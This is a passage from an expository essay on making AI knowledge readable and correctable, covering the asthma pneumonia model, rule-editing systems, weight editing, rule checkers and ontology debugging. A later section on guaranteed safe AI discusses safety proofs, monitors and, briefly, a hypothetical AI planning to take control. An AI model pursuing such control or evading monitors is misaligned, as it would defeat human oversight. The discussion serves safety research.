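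The networks had trained on the same kind of data, so the researchers assumed that the networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew several ways to correct this, such as removing asthma from the records or retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they decided against using the networks on real patients because they could not tell what else needed correcting. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received unusually aggressive care, and a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. An engineer could have tested for this by comparing the network's results on two records that differed only in pregnancy, but only after thinking to check pregnancy. Reading the rules could not reveal every such error, because the more accurate network might also have picked up harmful patterns that the rule learner had missed.

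The researchers chose logistic regression for the trial. The model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it from negative to positive or zero.

This example is a strong case for being able to read what a system has learned. It isn't evidence for or against writing knowledge by hand, because a learning program produced the rule. It is also weaker evidence that the networks had learned the same pattern. Caruana and colleagues wrote that they "certainly" had, but Caruana wrote "probably" in later slides, and neither source reports a test. No one knows how many patients a more accurate network would have saved.

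Twenty years later, the choice between accuracy and readability was less stark, at least for this problem. Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from one of the study's datasets. It adds up a separate score for each feature, plus scores for a few pairs of features:

*log-odds of death = baseline + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)*

The log-odds is another way of writing a probability, in which zero means a 50% chance of death. Each *xᵢ* is one feature, such as age, and training determines the shape of each curve *fᵢ*. An engineer can plot each curve as a graph of risk against that feature, and each pair of features as a heat map. The model had 46 features and 10 pairs. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. In the 1990s, the neural networks had beaten logistic regression on the same dataset by about 0.02, so the readable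 model was about as accurate as the networks.

The model also learned that asthma lowers risk. Caruana and colleagues could delete or redraw the graph for asthma, and because they had set the average of each graph to zero, deleting one would not shift the model's average prediction. In other graphs, they found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower risk, perhaps for the same reason as asthma. Nobody had noticed either in the 1990s. The graph for heart rate had an odd shape, which led them to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Whoever recorded the data had apparently entered every normal heart rate as zero.

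It is easy to delete the asthma graph but harder to decide what should replace it. The records contain few asthmatic patients who went without intensive treatment, so they can't show how high the risk would have been without it. A doctor would have to supply that number. A person also needs to know what the model is for to judge whether the graph is wrong at all. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, remarks that the original model is a good one for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many asthmatic patients will die given the care they normally get, and the model predicts that correctly.

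The method became harder to use as the number of features grew. Caruana and colleagues also built a model with 3,956 features and more than 4,000 graphs to predict which patients would return to the hospital within 30 days. For each of three patients, they looked at only the six graphs that added most to the predicted risk. Much like MYCIN's traces, this explains one answer at a time, so someone would see a graph like the asthma one only if it mattered for a patient they were looking at. Even then, a graph that wrongly lowers a patient's predicted risk would be near the bottom of a list sorted by added risk.

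### Edits that must pass a test

With TEIRESIAS, the expert had to find the error and think of the new rule. *Kintsugi* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, May 2026) describes a system, also called Kintsugi, in which a language model does most of that work. The system has a knowledge base of rules for acting in an environment, such as a simulated house, and a simple program that follows them. The language model runs only between attempts, when it reads the records of what went wrong and proposes a change to the knowledge base.

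In one example, the system picked up an object, went to the cabinet where it had to put the object, and kept trying to put it inside even though the cabinet was closed. The proposed edit added a rule, OpenGoalRecep. Under this rule, the system opens a container if the task is to put an object away, the system is holding the object and has reached the right container, and the container can open but is closed. An existing rule could then put the object inside.

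Each proposal has to say which part of the knowledge base it changes, what evidence prompted it, and which tests should improve. A conventional program, with no language model involved, decides whether to accept it:

1. The edit must have the right form. The program rejects a rule that refers to a condition or action that doesn't exist.
2. The new knowledge base must do at least as well as the old one on a protected set of tasks. For the cabinet rule, these included open containers and surfaces that don't open.
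3. It must do better on the tasks that prompted the edit. If it does equally well on those, it must improve on some other measure that the researchers chose beforehand, such as making fewer invalid moves.

The second condition is *M*(*K′*) ≥ *M*(*K*), where *K* is the old knowledge base, *K′* is the new one, and *M* is the success rate on the protected tasks. Checking this condition would have caught the problem with Ruby the robin if the protected set had included a question about Ruby. Some sensible-looking edits fail the check. For example, a rule to open every container helps with closed cabinets but wastes moves elsewhere.

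Cao and colleagues tested Kintsugi on three sets of text-based tasks. ALFWorld has 134 household games, such as heating something in a microwave and putting it away. WebShop has 100 shopping sessions, and TextCraft has 100 items to make from recipes. The table compares Kintsugi with two agents in which a language model chooses each action. ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions, and Dual Memory keeps separate memories for progress toward the goal and for which actions are possible. The table also shows three versions of a test in which GPT-4o, a language model, played the games with different kinds of access to Kintsugi's finished knowledge base.

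| What chose the actions | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 76.9% | 32% | 62% |
| Dual Memory | 94.8% | 51% | 94% |
| GPT-4o without the knowledge base | 39.5% | 21% | 53% |
| GPT-4o with the knowledge base in its prompt | 50% | 47% | 55% |
| GPT-4o looking things up in the knowledge base | 97.8% | 36% | 97% |
| Kintsugi's rule-following program | 100% | 52% | 100% |

In ALFWorld, the knowledge base began with no rules for the tasks, and the system solved none of the 134 games. After eight edits for finding objects and putting them away, it solved 41. Two more edits, for looking at an object under a lamp, raised the total to 59, and three for cleaning, heating and cooling raised it to 134. None of the later edits caused the system to fail a game it had already solved.

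The perfect scores are less impressive than they look. Cao and colleagues copied the scores for ReAct and Dual Memory from earlier papers, and the record of edits counts successes on the same 134 games as the final score. The system kept receiving repairs until it could solve those games, so the comparison with the other agents isn't fair. They describe the result as "closure" on a particular set of tasks and don't take it as evidence of wider ability. The evidence that the edits were local is better, because it shows what happened to the other games each time a few rules changed.

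The shopping tasks were harder because the product descriptions often left out the detail that mattered, and no new rule could supply it. In simulated robot-arm tasks, the system succeeded in 68 of 75 attempts but failed all five attempts to hang up a tool. An engineer reading the knowledge base would not have found a faulty rule, because the rules put the steps in a sensible order. The robot had no reliable way to hold the frame in place during the insertion.

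Cao and colleagues also removed parts of the finished ALFWorld knowledge base to see what would stop working. Without the rules for choosing actions, the system solved none of 120 games. It still solved all 120 without the whole layer that describes what each action requires and what effects it has. That layer states that an object has to be in hand before the system can put it down, but in ordinary play the system picked things up even when that statement was removed. An engineer reading the statement could reasonably mistake it for the reason the system picks things up. Someone therefore has to test which statements cause the behavior, even in a knowledge base designed to be executable.

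### Editing a fact in a network's weights

Researchers have also tried to change single facts in neural networks. The best-known early method is ROME, which Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Suppose a language model completes "The Space Needle is in" with "Seattle", and an engineer wants it to name a different city. In outline, the method works like this:

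1. Run the model on the sentence and save the numbers that each layer produces.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", so that the model no longer answers "Seattle".
3. Put the saved numbers back, one place at a time, and see which of them restore the answer. Meng and colleagues found a strong effect in the middle layers, at the last word of the subject's name.
4. Treat a table of weights *W* in one of those layers as a memory. A pattern *k* that stands for the Space Needle goes in, and a pattern *v* that carries facts about it comes out.
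5. Find a new output pattern *v′* that makes the model name the new city, and change *W* so that *k* now produces *v′*.

The change to the weights is

*W′ = W + (v′ − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)*

where *C* summarizes the input patterns that this layer usually receives. Multiplying *W′* by *k* gives exactly *v′*, and the term with *C* keeps the disturbance to other patterns small. The formula alters a large table of weights to change one fact, whereas the cabinet rule was one new entry in a file.

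Peter Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that the results of the search in steps 1 to 3 were little help in choosing the best layer to edit. An engineer could often change the fact just as well in a layer where the search had not located it.

A larger difference is whether correcting one piece of knowledge also corrects the conclusions that depend on it. After TEIRESIAS added its rule, MYCIN worked out its conclusions again and corrected all three errors, although the rule did not mention any of the three organisms involved. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Roi Cohen and colleagues tested whether edited language models did anything similar. For example, if an engineer changes a model's answer about who someone's father is, its answer about that person's siblings should often change too. The editing methods they tested frequently changed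 the edited fact but not the related answers.

Later work cast doubt on whether the methods reliably changed even the fact itself. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Wanli Yang, Fei Sun and colleagues tested edited models on ordinary question answering and found a success rate of about 38.5%, where earlier work had reported about 96%. The rates differed mainly because earlier tests had given the model the preceding words of the correct answer as it produced each new word. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits to one model, one after another, as an engineer maintaining it might, the methods failed badly.

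Knowledge bases have a milder version of the same problem. The engine updates a conclusion only if it derives that conclusion from the statement that changed. If somebody has typed in the siblings as separate facts, those facts stay the same until somebody corrects them, but an engineer can search the file for them.

### Whether reading helps people notice mistakes

This argument depends on people being better at noticing a system's errors when they can see how it works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people in total, and the results were not encouraging.

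The participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model. The model multiplied each feature of an apartment, such as its floor area, by a fixed amount and added up the results. Some participants saw those amounts, and others saw only the predicted price. One version of the model used two features, and another used eight. Everyone saw the same apartments with the same details, and the predictions were the same for nearly all the apartments, so the groups differed only in how much of the model they could see.

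In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the inside of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model followed that model's, even though following the two-feature model more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

The last apartment was chosen so that the model would misprice it. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see that figure corrected the prediction less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average, had the same result.

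Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that seeing inside the model gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. Two further experiments support this. In one, participants estimated all the prices themselves before they heard about the model, and those who then saw inside it corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the other, some participants saw a note that the apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing inside the model essentially disappeared.

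The experiments count against the idea that showing users how a system works is enough to make them catch its errors. The participants were members of the public recruited online, who were paid $2.50 in each of the first two experiments. Because they had no reason to study the model as an engineer would and couldn't change it, the experiments don't show that WHY and HOW were useless to the people who maintained MYCIN.

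The kind of error probably matters as well. The asthma rule sounded false, so anyone who read it could object. In the apartment model, adding $350,000 for a bathroom was reasonable for most apartments in that neighborhood, but people had to notice that the model had no term for the number of bathrooms relative to bedrooms. The expert using TEIRESIAS also had to find something missing, and he did, but he had started with his own view of which organisms were responsible. The third apartment experiment put people in a similar position by having them commit to a price first. An engineer could do the same by writing down the expected answer to a test case before looking at the system's answer or its trace.

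## What can be checked and proved about a readable knowledge base

Running a system on test cases reveals an error only if somebody thinks of the right case. Engineers can also look for faults in the statements themselves. If one rule lowers a patient's dose and another leaves it unchanged in the same circumstances, at least one of them is wrong, and an engineer can find that out before the system advises on any patient.

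### Checking rules before the system runs

In the early 1980s, a group at Stanford was building ONCOCIN, a program that advised physicians at a cancer clinic on patients receiving experimental treatments. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, describe a checker they wrote alongside it. They pointed out that even hundreds of test runs can rarely guarantee that a knowledge base is free of errors, and that a half-written system may not be able to run any tests. Their checker looked for four kinds of fault:

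- Conflict: two rules apply in the same situation and give different results.
- Redundancy: two rules apply in the same situation and give the same result.
- Subsumption: two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions. Whenever the stricter rule applies, the looser one does too.
- Missing rules: a situation calls for a result, and no rule supplies it.

The checker took all the rules that set one value in one context, such as the dose of Cytoxan in a particular drug combination. It listed every condition those rules mentioned, made a table of every possible combination of these conditions, and marked which rules applied to each. The Cytoxan rules depended on three conditions, which gave eight combinations.

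| Do blood counts call for a lower dose? | Is it the first cycle of chemotherapy? | Is it the first cycle after significant radiation? | Rules that set the dose | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | 80 | No problem |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 67 and 667 | Redundancy |
| No | Yes | No | 76 (default) | No problem |
| Yes | Yes | No | None | Missing rule |
| No | No | Yes | 82 | No problem |
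| Yes | No | Yes | 69 and 600 | Conflict |
| No | No | No | 76 (default) | No problem |
| Yes | No | No | None | Missing rule |

Rule 76 could also have applied in the first and fifth rows, but it was a default rule, which ONCOCIN used only when every ordinary rule had failed, so the checker did not count this as a conflict. The real conflict concerned patients whose blood counts called for a lower dose, because rule 69 reduced the dose for that reason and rule 600 did not. An oncologist would probably suspect rule 600, but the checker could not determine which rule was wrong.

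Conflict between rules is always an error, but redundancy, subsumption and missing rules are not always errors. In ONCOCIN, a redundant rule did no harm until someone edited one copy and forgot the other. In MYCIN it would have done harm at once, because MYCIN combined two positive certainty factors *a* and *b* as *a + b*(1 − *a*). An accidental second copy of a rule worth 0.4 would have raised the certainty of its conclusion from 0.4 to 0.64. Subsumption can be deliberate, if an expert wants the stricter rule to add a little weight. A rule may be missing because its combination of conditions never occurs, as with Suwa and colleagues' examples of pregnant men and alcoholic infants. For these reasons they thought a checker should display possible errors and leave the expert to decide which were real.

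Suwa and colleagues ran the checker periodically as the knowledge base grew. It found rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked, along with conflicts and redundancies, which arose mostly because someone had given a rule the wrong context and so put it in the wrong table. The checker once proposed a rule for a meaningless combination of conditions. When the team discussed why it was meaningless, they realized that several separate yes-or-no conditions were really different values of a single condition. Suwa and colleagues give no totals, so it is hard to say how much testing the checker saved. They do report that the engineers and specialists found the tables much easier to interpret than a list of rules, a benefit that does not depend on the checker finding any errors.

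Later checkers looked for more kinds of fault. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* (1985) describes CHECK, a program for rule bases built with Lockheed's expert-system software. Besides the ONCOCIN faults, it looked for clauses that could never help reach a goal, and for circular rules. Suppose someone adds "everything with feathers is a bird" to the statements about Tux, which already include "every bird has feathers". To establish that Tux is a bird, an engine working backward might check whether Tux has feathers, then whether Tux is a bird, then whether Tux has feathers again, and never stop. Both rules are true of living animals, so circular rules can make an engine loop forever even when nothing in the knowledge base is false.

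### How a reasoner finds a contradiction

The ONCOCIN checker checked one table at a time and had no information about how the conditions were related. Given "every bird flies" and "no pig flies", such a checker would report a conflict for anything that is both a bird and a pig. An ontology reasoner uses all the statements together, so if they include "no pig is a bird", it can rule that combination out.

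One common method is to try to describe a possible world in which every statement is true. With the five statements about Tux, the attempt goes like this:

1. Tux is a penguin (statement 4).
2. Every penguin is a bird (statement 1), so Tux is a bird.
3. Every bird flies and has feathers (statements 2 and 5), so Tux flies and has feathers.
4. No penguin flies (statement 3), so Tux does not fly.

Tux can't both fly and not fly, so no world makes every statement true, and the knowledge base is inconsistent. Where a statement contains an "or", the reasoner tries each alternative and reports a contradiction only if they all fail. It can check other conclusions the same way. To find out whether every penguin must have feathers, it adds an imaginary penguin without feathers and looks for a contradiction.

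A contradiction in a knowledge base does more harm than a single wrong answer. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so a reasoner could use the conflict over Tux the penguin to prove anything about any other subject in the knowledge base. Someone has to find the statements responsible before the reasoner's conclusions can be trusted.

### Removing statements one at a time

A justification for a conclusion is a set of statements that implies the conclusion, but would no longer imply it if any statement were removed. A conclusion can have more than one justification, and some may contain fewer statements than others. A contradiction can also have a justification.

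Baader and Suntisrivaraporn, in *Debugging Snomed ct Using Axiom Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL+* (2008), describe the simplest way to find one. The program removes each statement in turn and asks the reasoner whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, the statement stays out. If it doesn't, the program puts the statement back. For the contradiction about Tux:

1. Remove "every penguin is a bird". Nothing now makes Tux a bird, so the contradiction disappears. Put the statement back.
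2. Remove "every bird flies". Nothing now makes Tux fly, so the contradiction disappears. Put it back.
3. Remove "no penguin flies". Tux simply flies. Put it back.
4. Remove "Tux is a penguin". The store no longer mentions anyone in particular. Put it back.
5. Remove "every bird has feathers". Tux still both flies and does not fly. Leave it out.

Statements 1 to 4 remain, and they are the justification, so an engineer can ignore the statement about feathers. This saves little effort in a store of five statements, but the same procedure works on a store of any size, given enough time.

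Since the contradiction needs all four statements, deleting any one of them restores consistency. The four repairs leave very different knowledge bases behind.

| Statement deleted | What the knowledge base then implies |
|---|---|
| 1. Every penguin is a bird | Tux does not fly, and nothing shows that he has feathers |
| 2. Every bird flies | Tux is a feathered bird that does not fly |
| 3. No penguin flies | Tux flies |
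| 4. Tux is a penguin | Nothing about Tux, and there can be no penguins |

The last repair leaves no individual penguin in the store, so the reasoner reports no contradiction. But the other statements still imply that any penguin would both fly and not fly, so the contradiction would return as soon as somebody entered another one. Reasoners therefore usually also list the classes that cannot have any members.

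A reader who knows about birds will choose to change statement 2, probably by adding an exception for penguins as before. The reasoner can confirm that this removes the contradiction, but it could confirm the same for the other three repairs.

A conclusion can also have several justifications. If someone had entered "Tux is a bird" as a separate fact, that fact and statements 2, 3 and 4 would form a second justification for the same contradiction. Deleting "every penguin is a bird" would then leave the contradiction in place. A repair has to remove or change at least one statement in every justification, and Baader and Suntisrivaraporn note that the number of justifications can grow exponentially with the size of the ontology.

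### The same contradiction with the names removed

If every symbol is renamed, as in the test derived from McDermott, the reasoner still finds the same contradiction and the removal procedure still returns the same four statements. But the engineer needs meaningful names to tell which statement is false. The table gives four ways to read the renamed statements. Each reading contains a believable mistake, and a different statement is false in each.

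| Renamed | Birds | Whales | Bats | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1(x) → G2(x) | Every penguin is a bird | **Every whale is a fish** | Every bat is a mammal | Every perpetual-motion machine is a machine |
| G2(x) → G3(x) | **Every bird flies** | Every fish has gills | Every mammal has a backbone | Every machine loses energy |
| G1(x) → not G3(x) | No penguin flies | No whale has gills | **No bat has a backbone** | No perpetual-motion machine loses energy |
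| G1(G4) | Tux is a penguin | Moby Dick is a whale | The animal in the attic is a bat | **The device in the shed is a perpetual-motion machine** |

(The false statement in each column is in bold.) An engineer who had only the left-hand column could not tell which statement to change, however good the reasoner was, because choosing the repair requires knowing what the symbols mean. The reasoner can detect the contradiction from the formal structure alone, so detection needs only the notation condition described earlier. Repair also needs accurate labels and a reader who knows the subject.

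Programs can offer some help with the choice. A statement that appears in the justifications of fifty errors is a reasonable first suspect, but it might be a true statement that much of the ontology depends on.

### A finger amputation in SNOMED CT

A knowledge base can have the right form and still imply something false. One example is SNOMED CT, a medical ontology whose terms clinicians use in health records. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn studied its January 2005 release, which contained 379,704 logical statements and implied that every amputation of a finger was an amputation of a hand.

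No reasoner could have reported this as a contradiction, because the logic behind SNOMED CT had no way to express "not", and without it no statement could contradict another. The logic was deliberately simple so that a reasoner could work through a very large ontology in a reasonable time. Somebody who knew the difference between a finger and a hand had to notice that the conclusion was wrong.

The error came from the way SNOMED CT represented parts of the body. For each part it had three concepts: the whole hand, the proper parts of the hand, and a "hand structure" that covered both. A simplified version of the reasoning is:

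1. An amputation of a finger is an amputation whose site is a finger structure.
2. Every finger structure is a proper part of the hand.
3. Every proper part of the hand is a hand structure.
4. Any amputation whose site is a hand structure is an amputation of a hand.

Each statement looks sensible on its own, and if "injury" replaces "amputation" throughout, the four statements imply that an injury to a finger is an injury to the hand, which is true. The two justifications have the same form, so a check on form alone could not accept the one about injuries and reject the one about amputations. The remedy was to define amputations by the whole finger or the whole hand instead of by the structure.

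Finding the responsible statements in the full ontology was a computing problem in its own right. Removing one statement at a time required a separate test for each of the 379,704 statements, and the program had not finished after 24 hours. A faster version works by halves. It splits the ontology in two and asks whether either half is enough to produce the conclusion. If so, it discards the other half and repeats the process. If not, it searches each half while keeping the necessary parts of the other. For a justification of *m* statements in an ontology of *n*, the number of tests grows roughly as

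*(m − 1) + m log(n/m)*

which comes to about a hundred tests for a justification of nine statements. This version took 26 minutes to find the six statements behind the amputation error.

The last improvement was to discard most of the ontology before searching for a justification. The program begins with the name "amputation of finger". Whenever it has collected every name in a statement's condition, it adds that statement and the names in its conclusion, until there is nothing left to add. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn proved that the resulting collection contains every justification for any conclusion that places the starting concept in a broader class. For finger amputations, the collection held 57 statements and took 0.04 seconds to build. Finding the justification in it took another half second, and a further check showed that there were no other justifications.

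Other audits of SNOMED CT have looked for the same kinds of fault as the ONCOCIN checker. In one release, 35,010 of 296,433 concepts (12%) had definitions with redundant parts. These don't make any conclusion false, but they give editors more to maintain. According to SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT OWL Reference Set Specification*, the international release now includes its logical definitions in OWL, a standard language for ontologies. Anyone with a copy can therefore run a reasoner on them.

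### Whether people can follow a justification

A justification cuts hundreds of thousands of statements down to a few, but a person still has to understand those few. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn studied how many there usually are in SNOMED CT. The ontology implied more than five million conclusions about its concepts, too many to test, so they sampled 0.5% of the concepts in each main category and computed justifications for the conclusions about them. Of these justifications, 78% had ten statements or fewer.

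| Category | Conclusions sampled | Average size of a justification | Largest | Share with only one justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical findings | 11,112 | 9.0 | 34 | 63% |
| Procedures | 5,183 | 8.7 | 36 | 66% |
| Body structures | 4,738 | 5.5 | 18 | 64% |

Nine statements is a manageable amount of reading. But the last column shows that more than a third of the sampled conclusions about clinical findings had at least two justifications, so an editor who broke only one justification would not remove the unwanted conclusion.

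Length is also a poor guide to difficulty. Matthew Horridge and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Complexity of OWL Justifications* (2011), discuss an ontology of movies that implied that there could be no people. Put into English, the justification is short:

- No person is a movie.
- Everything R-rated is a movie. (The ontology stated this in two steps.)
- Something is R-rated if it has a thriller script, or if all its violence levels are high.
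- Anything with a violence level is a movie.

Most readers will not see at first how this rules out people. If a person has a violence level, the last statement makes that person a movie. If a person has no violence level, then "all its violence levels are high" is true, because the person has no violence level that isn't high. That makes the person R-rated, and so a movie. Either way the person is a movie, but no person is a movie, so there can be no people. The faulty statement is the definition of "R-rated", which was presumably meant to cover only things that have a violence level.

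Horridge and colleagues developed a measure of how hard a justification should be to understand, calculated from the form of its statements. They tested it by showing justifications to students on a master's course in ontologies and asking whether the conclusion followed. The measure was broadly successful at predicting which ones the students would find hard. The students had training in the notation, so a doctor checking a medical ontology might well do worse. A minimal set of statements shows where the fault must be, but people often need the intermediate steps too. MYCIN's physicians could similarly ask WHY more than once.

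### Proving that an AI system will behave safely

The checks so far concern the knowledge base alone. Some researchers want to go further and prove things about what an AI system will do. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of proposals with three components:

- A world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world outside it.
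- A safety specification, which is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier, which produces a proof, or some other guarantee with a number attached, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

If *M* is the world model and *S* the specification, a typical guarantee has the form

*P(the system violates S, according to M) ≤ δ*

where *δ* is a risk that society has decided to accept. In the strictest case *δ* is zero.

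One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is a language model that translates old programs from the programming language C into Rust. The specification is that the new program does the same thing as the old one and lacks certain kinds of security hole. The world model describes which inputs the program can receive and what an attacker can and cannot do. Another example is a system for diagnosing patients, which would need a model of the human body and of whatever in the environment causes disease. The second example is far more ambitious than the first, and Dalrymple and colleagues present some of their examples as goals that nobody has yet achieved.

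Under the proposal, people need to be able to read the world model and the specification, because a proof based on a false model or the wrong specification is worthless. The AI system itself can remain an unreadable neural network, since the guarantee depends only on its behavior. People don't have to read the proof either, because a proof checker can be a few hundred lines of code, and anyone who trusts that code can accept a proof too long for a person to follow.

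Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so that assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the code |
| 1 | A trained simulator that people cannot read |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, which people test by checking how much credence it gives to models that humans have made |
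| 3 | Causal models, perhaps made with machine learning, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and other systems in known surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues think writing a model by hand is likely to give the best understanding of its assumptions. They doubt this can work for systems that deal with human users, ecosystems or the world economy, and for those systems they expect machines to produce most of the model. Language models, for example, could write it as a program that people can inspect.

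People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues call it "dubious" to assume that any model of human behavior could be both readable and highly accurate. They propose giving up on accuracy instead. A model for a self-driving car might allow a pedestrian to walk in any direction at up to some speed, and the verifier would have to show that the car is safe for every such movement. Such a model is easy to read, but the car may have to drive very cautiously to be proved safe.

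### The gap between the model and the world

The main objection is that such a proof covers the model and not the world. An engine could likewise prove from the statements about Tux that he flies. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs were about the software and relied on assumptions that the attacks violated.

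They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose there is reason to believe that the model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step. If a verifier proves that the system is safe over *n* steps according to the model, the probability that it is really safe over those steps is at least

*(1 − ε)ⁿ*

With a thousand steps and an *ε* of one in a million, that is 99.9%, and with an *ε* of one in a thousand, it is 37%. The formula shows how good the model has to be, but the proof cannot supply the value of *ε*. Somebody has to estimate it by comparing the model with the world, using experiments or expert knowledge, and this is hardest in the new situations where a powerful AI system might do the most damage.

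They also reply that the most dangerous AIs, those that could carry out a complicated plan to take control, would have to predict the world accurately, so if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models are possible too. This seems right, but it shows only that the world is predictable enough. The accurate model might exist only in the AI's own weights, and the proposal needs one that people can audit.

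Their most persuasive reply is that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. A company that tests its system and then releases it assumes the tests resemble what users will do. A world model makes such assumptions explicit, so critics can dispute them one by one, as Bar-Hillel disputed McCarthy's premise about "at". This is an advantage over hidden assumptions, provided the model is short and clear enough for critics to find the bad premise.

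### The British research program in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. Dalrymple was the program's first director. In April 2025, nine teams were working on safety guarantees for AI in critical sectors, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA has since changed the plan considerably.

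In November 2025 ARIA canceled the part of the program that would have trained specialized AI to build models and proofs. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, and he now expected many of the necessary abilities to emerge without ARIA's help. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its main effort to cybersecurity. By late 2026 it was funding eight projects, with a total of £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove that software and hardware in everyday use are correct, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. One aim is to protect code that runs on millions of Android phones.

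In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper" has become less likely. The program is now meant to make society more resilient, and it is due to end in late 2027. Energy grids, clinical trials and supply chains remain possible uses, but most of that work has yet to be done.

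Software is a sensible place to start because a programming language has exact rules, which makes the world model much easier to get right than a model of a patient or an economy. In HACMS, an American military research program, verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board. This is good evidence that a proof about a model can hold in the world when the model is accurate enough, but it is little help in judging whether anyone could write a comparable model of a hospital.

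Proofs are also becoming easier to produce as machines learn to write them. In Ammann's account, trust then depends on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, "exactly the artifacts humans need to understand and audit carefully". ARIA is funding work on tools to help with this, for instance by finding edge cases and hidden assumptions to show to a human reviewer. It also wants monitors that compare a running system's observations with the world model and raise an alarm when the two disagree. Such a monitor would have caught the mistake about Tux the first time he tried to fly and couldn't.

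## Writing common sense by hand

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that people could write an adequate model of human society by hand. The longest attempt at something similar is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984 and worked on until his death in 2023. He wanted a knowledge base of common sense, the things people know but rarely write down because they are too obvious. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives the examples that you have to be awake to eat, and that cutting a lump of peanut butter in half makes two lumps of peanut butter, but cutting a table in half doesn't make two tables.

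Programs like MYCIN had no such knowledge. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a 2006 paper from Cyc's developers, describes a program whose rules about skin diseases were useless for anything else. Nothing in such a program rules out diseases in inanimate objects, so a user who described the spots on a rusty car might get a diagnosis of measles. Lenat called this brittleness. He also wanted to ease the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, the slowness and cost of getting knowledge out of people and into a formal knowledge base, and he argued for doing so by having people write down a great deal more.

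### Why Lenat thought people had to go first

The argument grew out of two of Lenat's earlier programs. AM, which he wrote for his doctoral thesis in 1976, began with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 rules of thumb for what to try next. It arrived at the natural numbers and the primes, but then stopped producing interesting results. Lenat thought it had exhausted its rules of thumb, so he designed his next program, EURISKO, to invent new ones. In 1981 EURISKO helped him win a tournament for a war game in which players designed fleets of spaceships. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%, because each morning he had deleted bad rules it had produced overnight and added others. EURISKO also eventually stopped producing new ideas.

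From this Lenat drew a lesson that he defended for the rest of his life. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. AM and EURISKO stopped making discoveries because they contained too little knowledge.
2. A learner takes in something new by relating it to what it already knows, so a program that knows little can learn little.
3. Reading doesn't get around this. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", a reader has to know something about police and demonstrators to tell who "they" are. If the sentence ends "because they advocated violence", the answer changes.
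4. So a program cannot get its first large body of knowledge by learning or by reading.
5. People therefore have to write it. Once there is enough, the program can acquire the rest for itself.

Lenat compared writing knowledge by hand to priming a pump. He thought that about a million statements would be enough, and that learning and reading could begin to replace hand entry in the mid-1990s. In 1993 he and Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years, argued that content was the bottleneck in building such systems. If so, a better inference engine would not much help a program that had little knowledge to reason with.

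The evidence for the first step is thin. In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown gave a different reason for AM's success and its limits. AM stored its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp. In Lisp, a small change to a mathematical function often produces another interesting function, but a small change to a rule of thumb usually produces nonsense. More knowledge would not have fixed this fault in the program's design. Lenat then created a new language for EURISKO's rules, and the program still ran out of new discoveries, which supports his argument. But both programs were the work of one person, who never published their source code.

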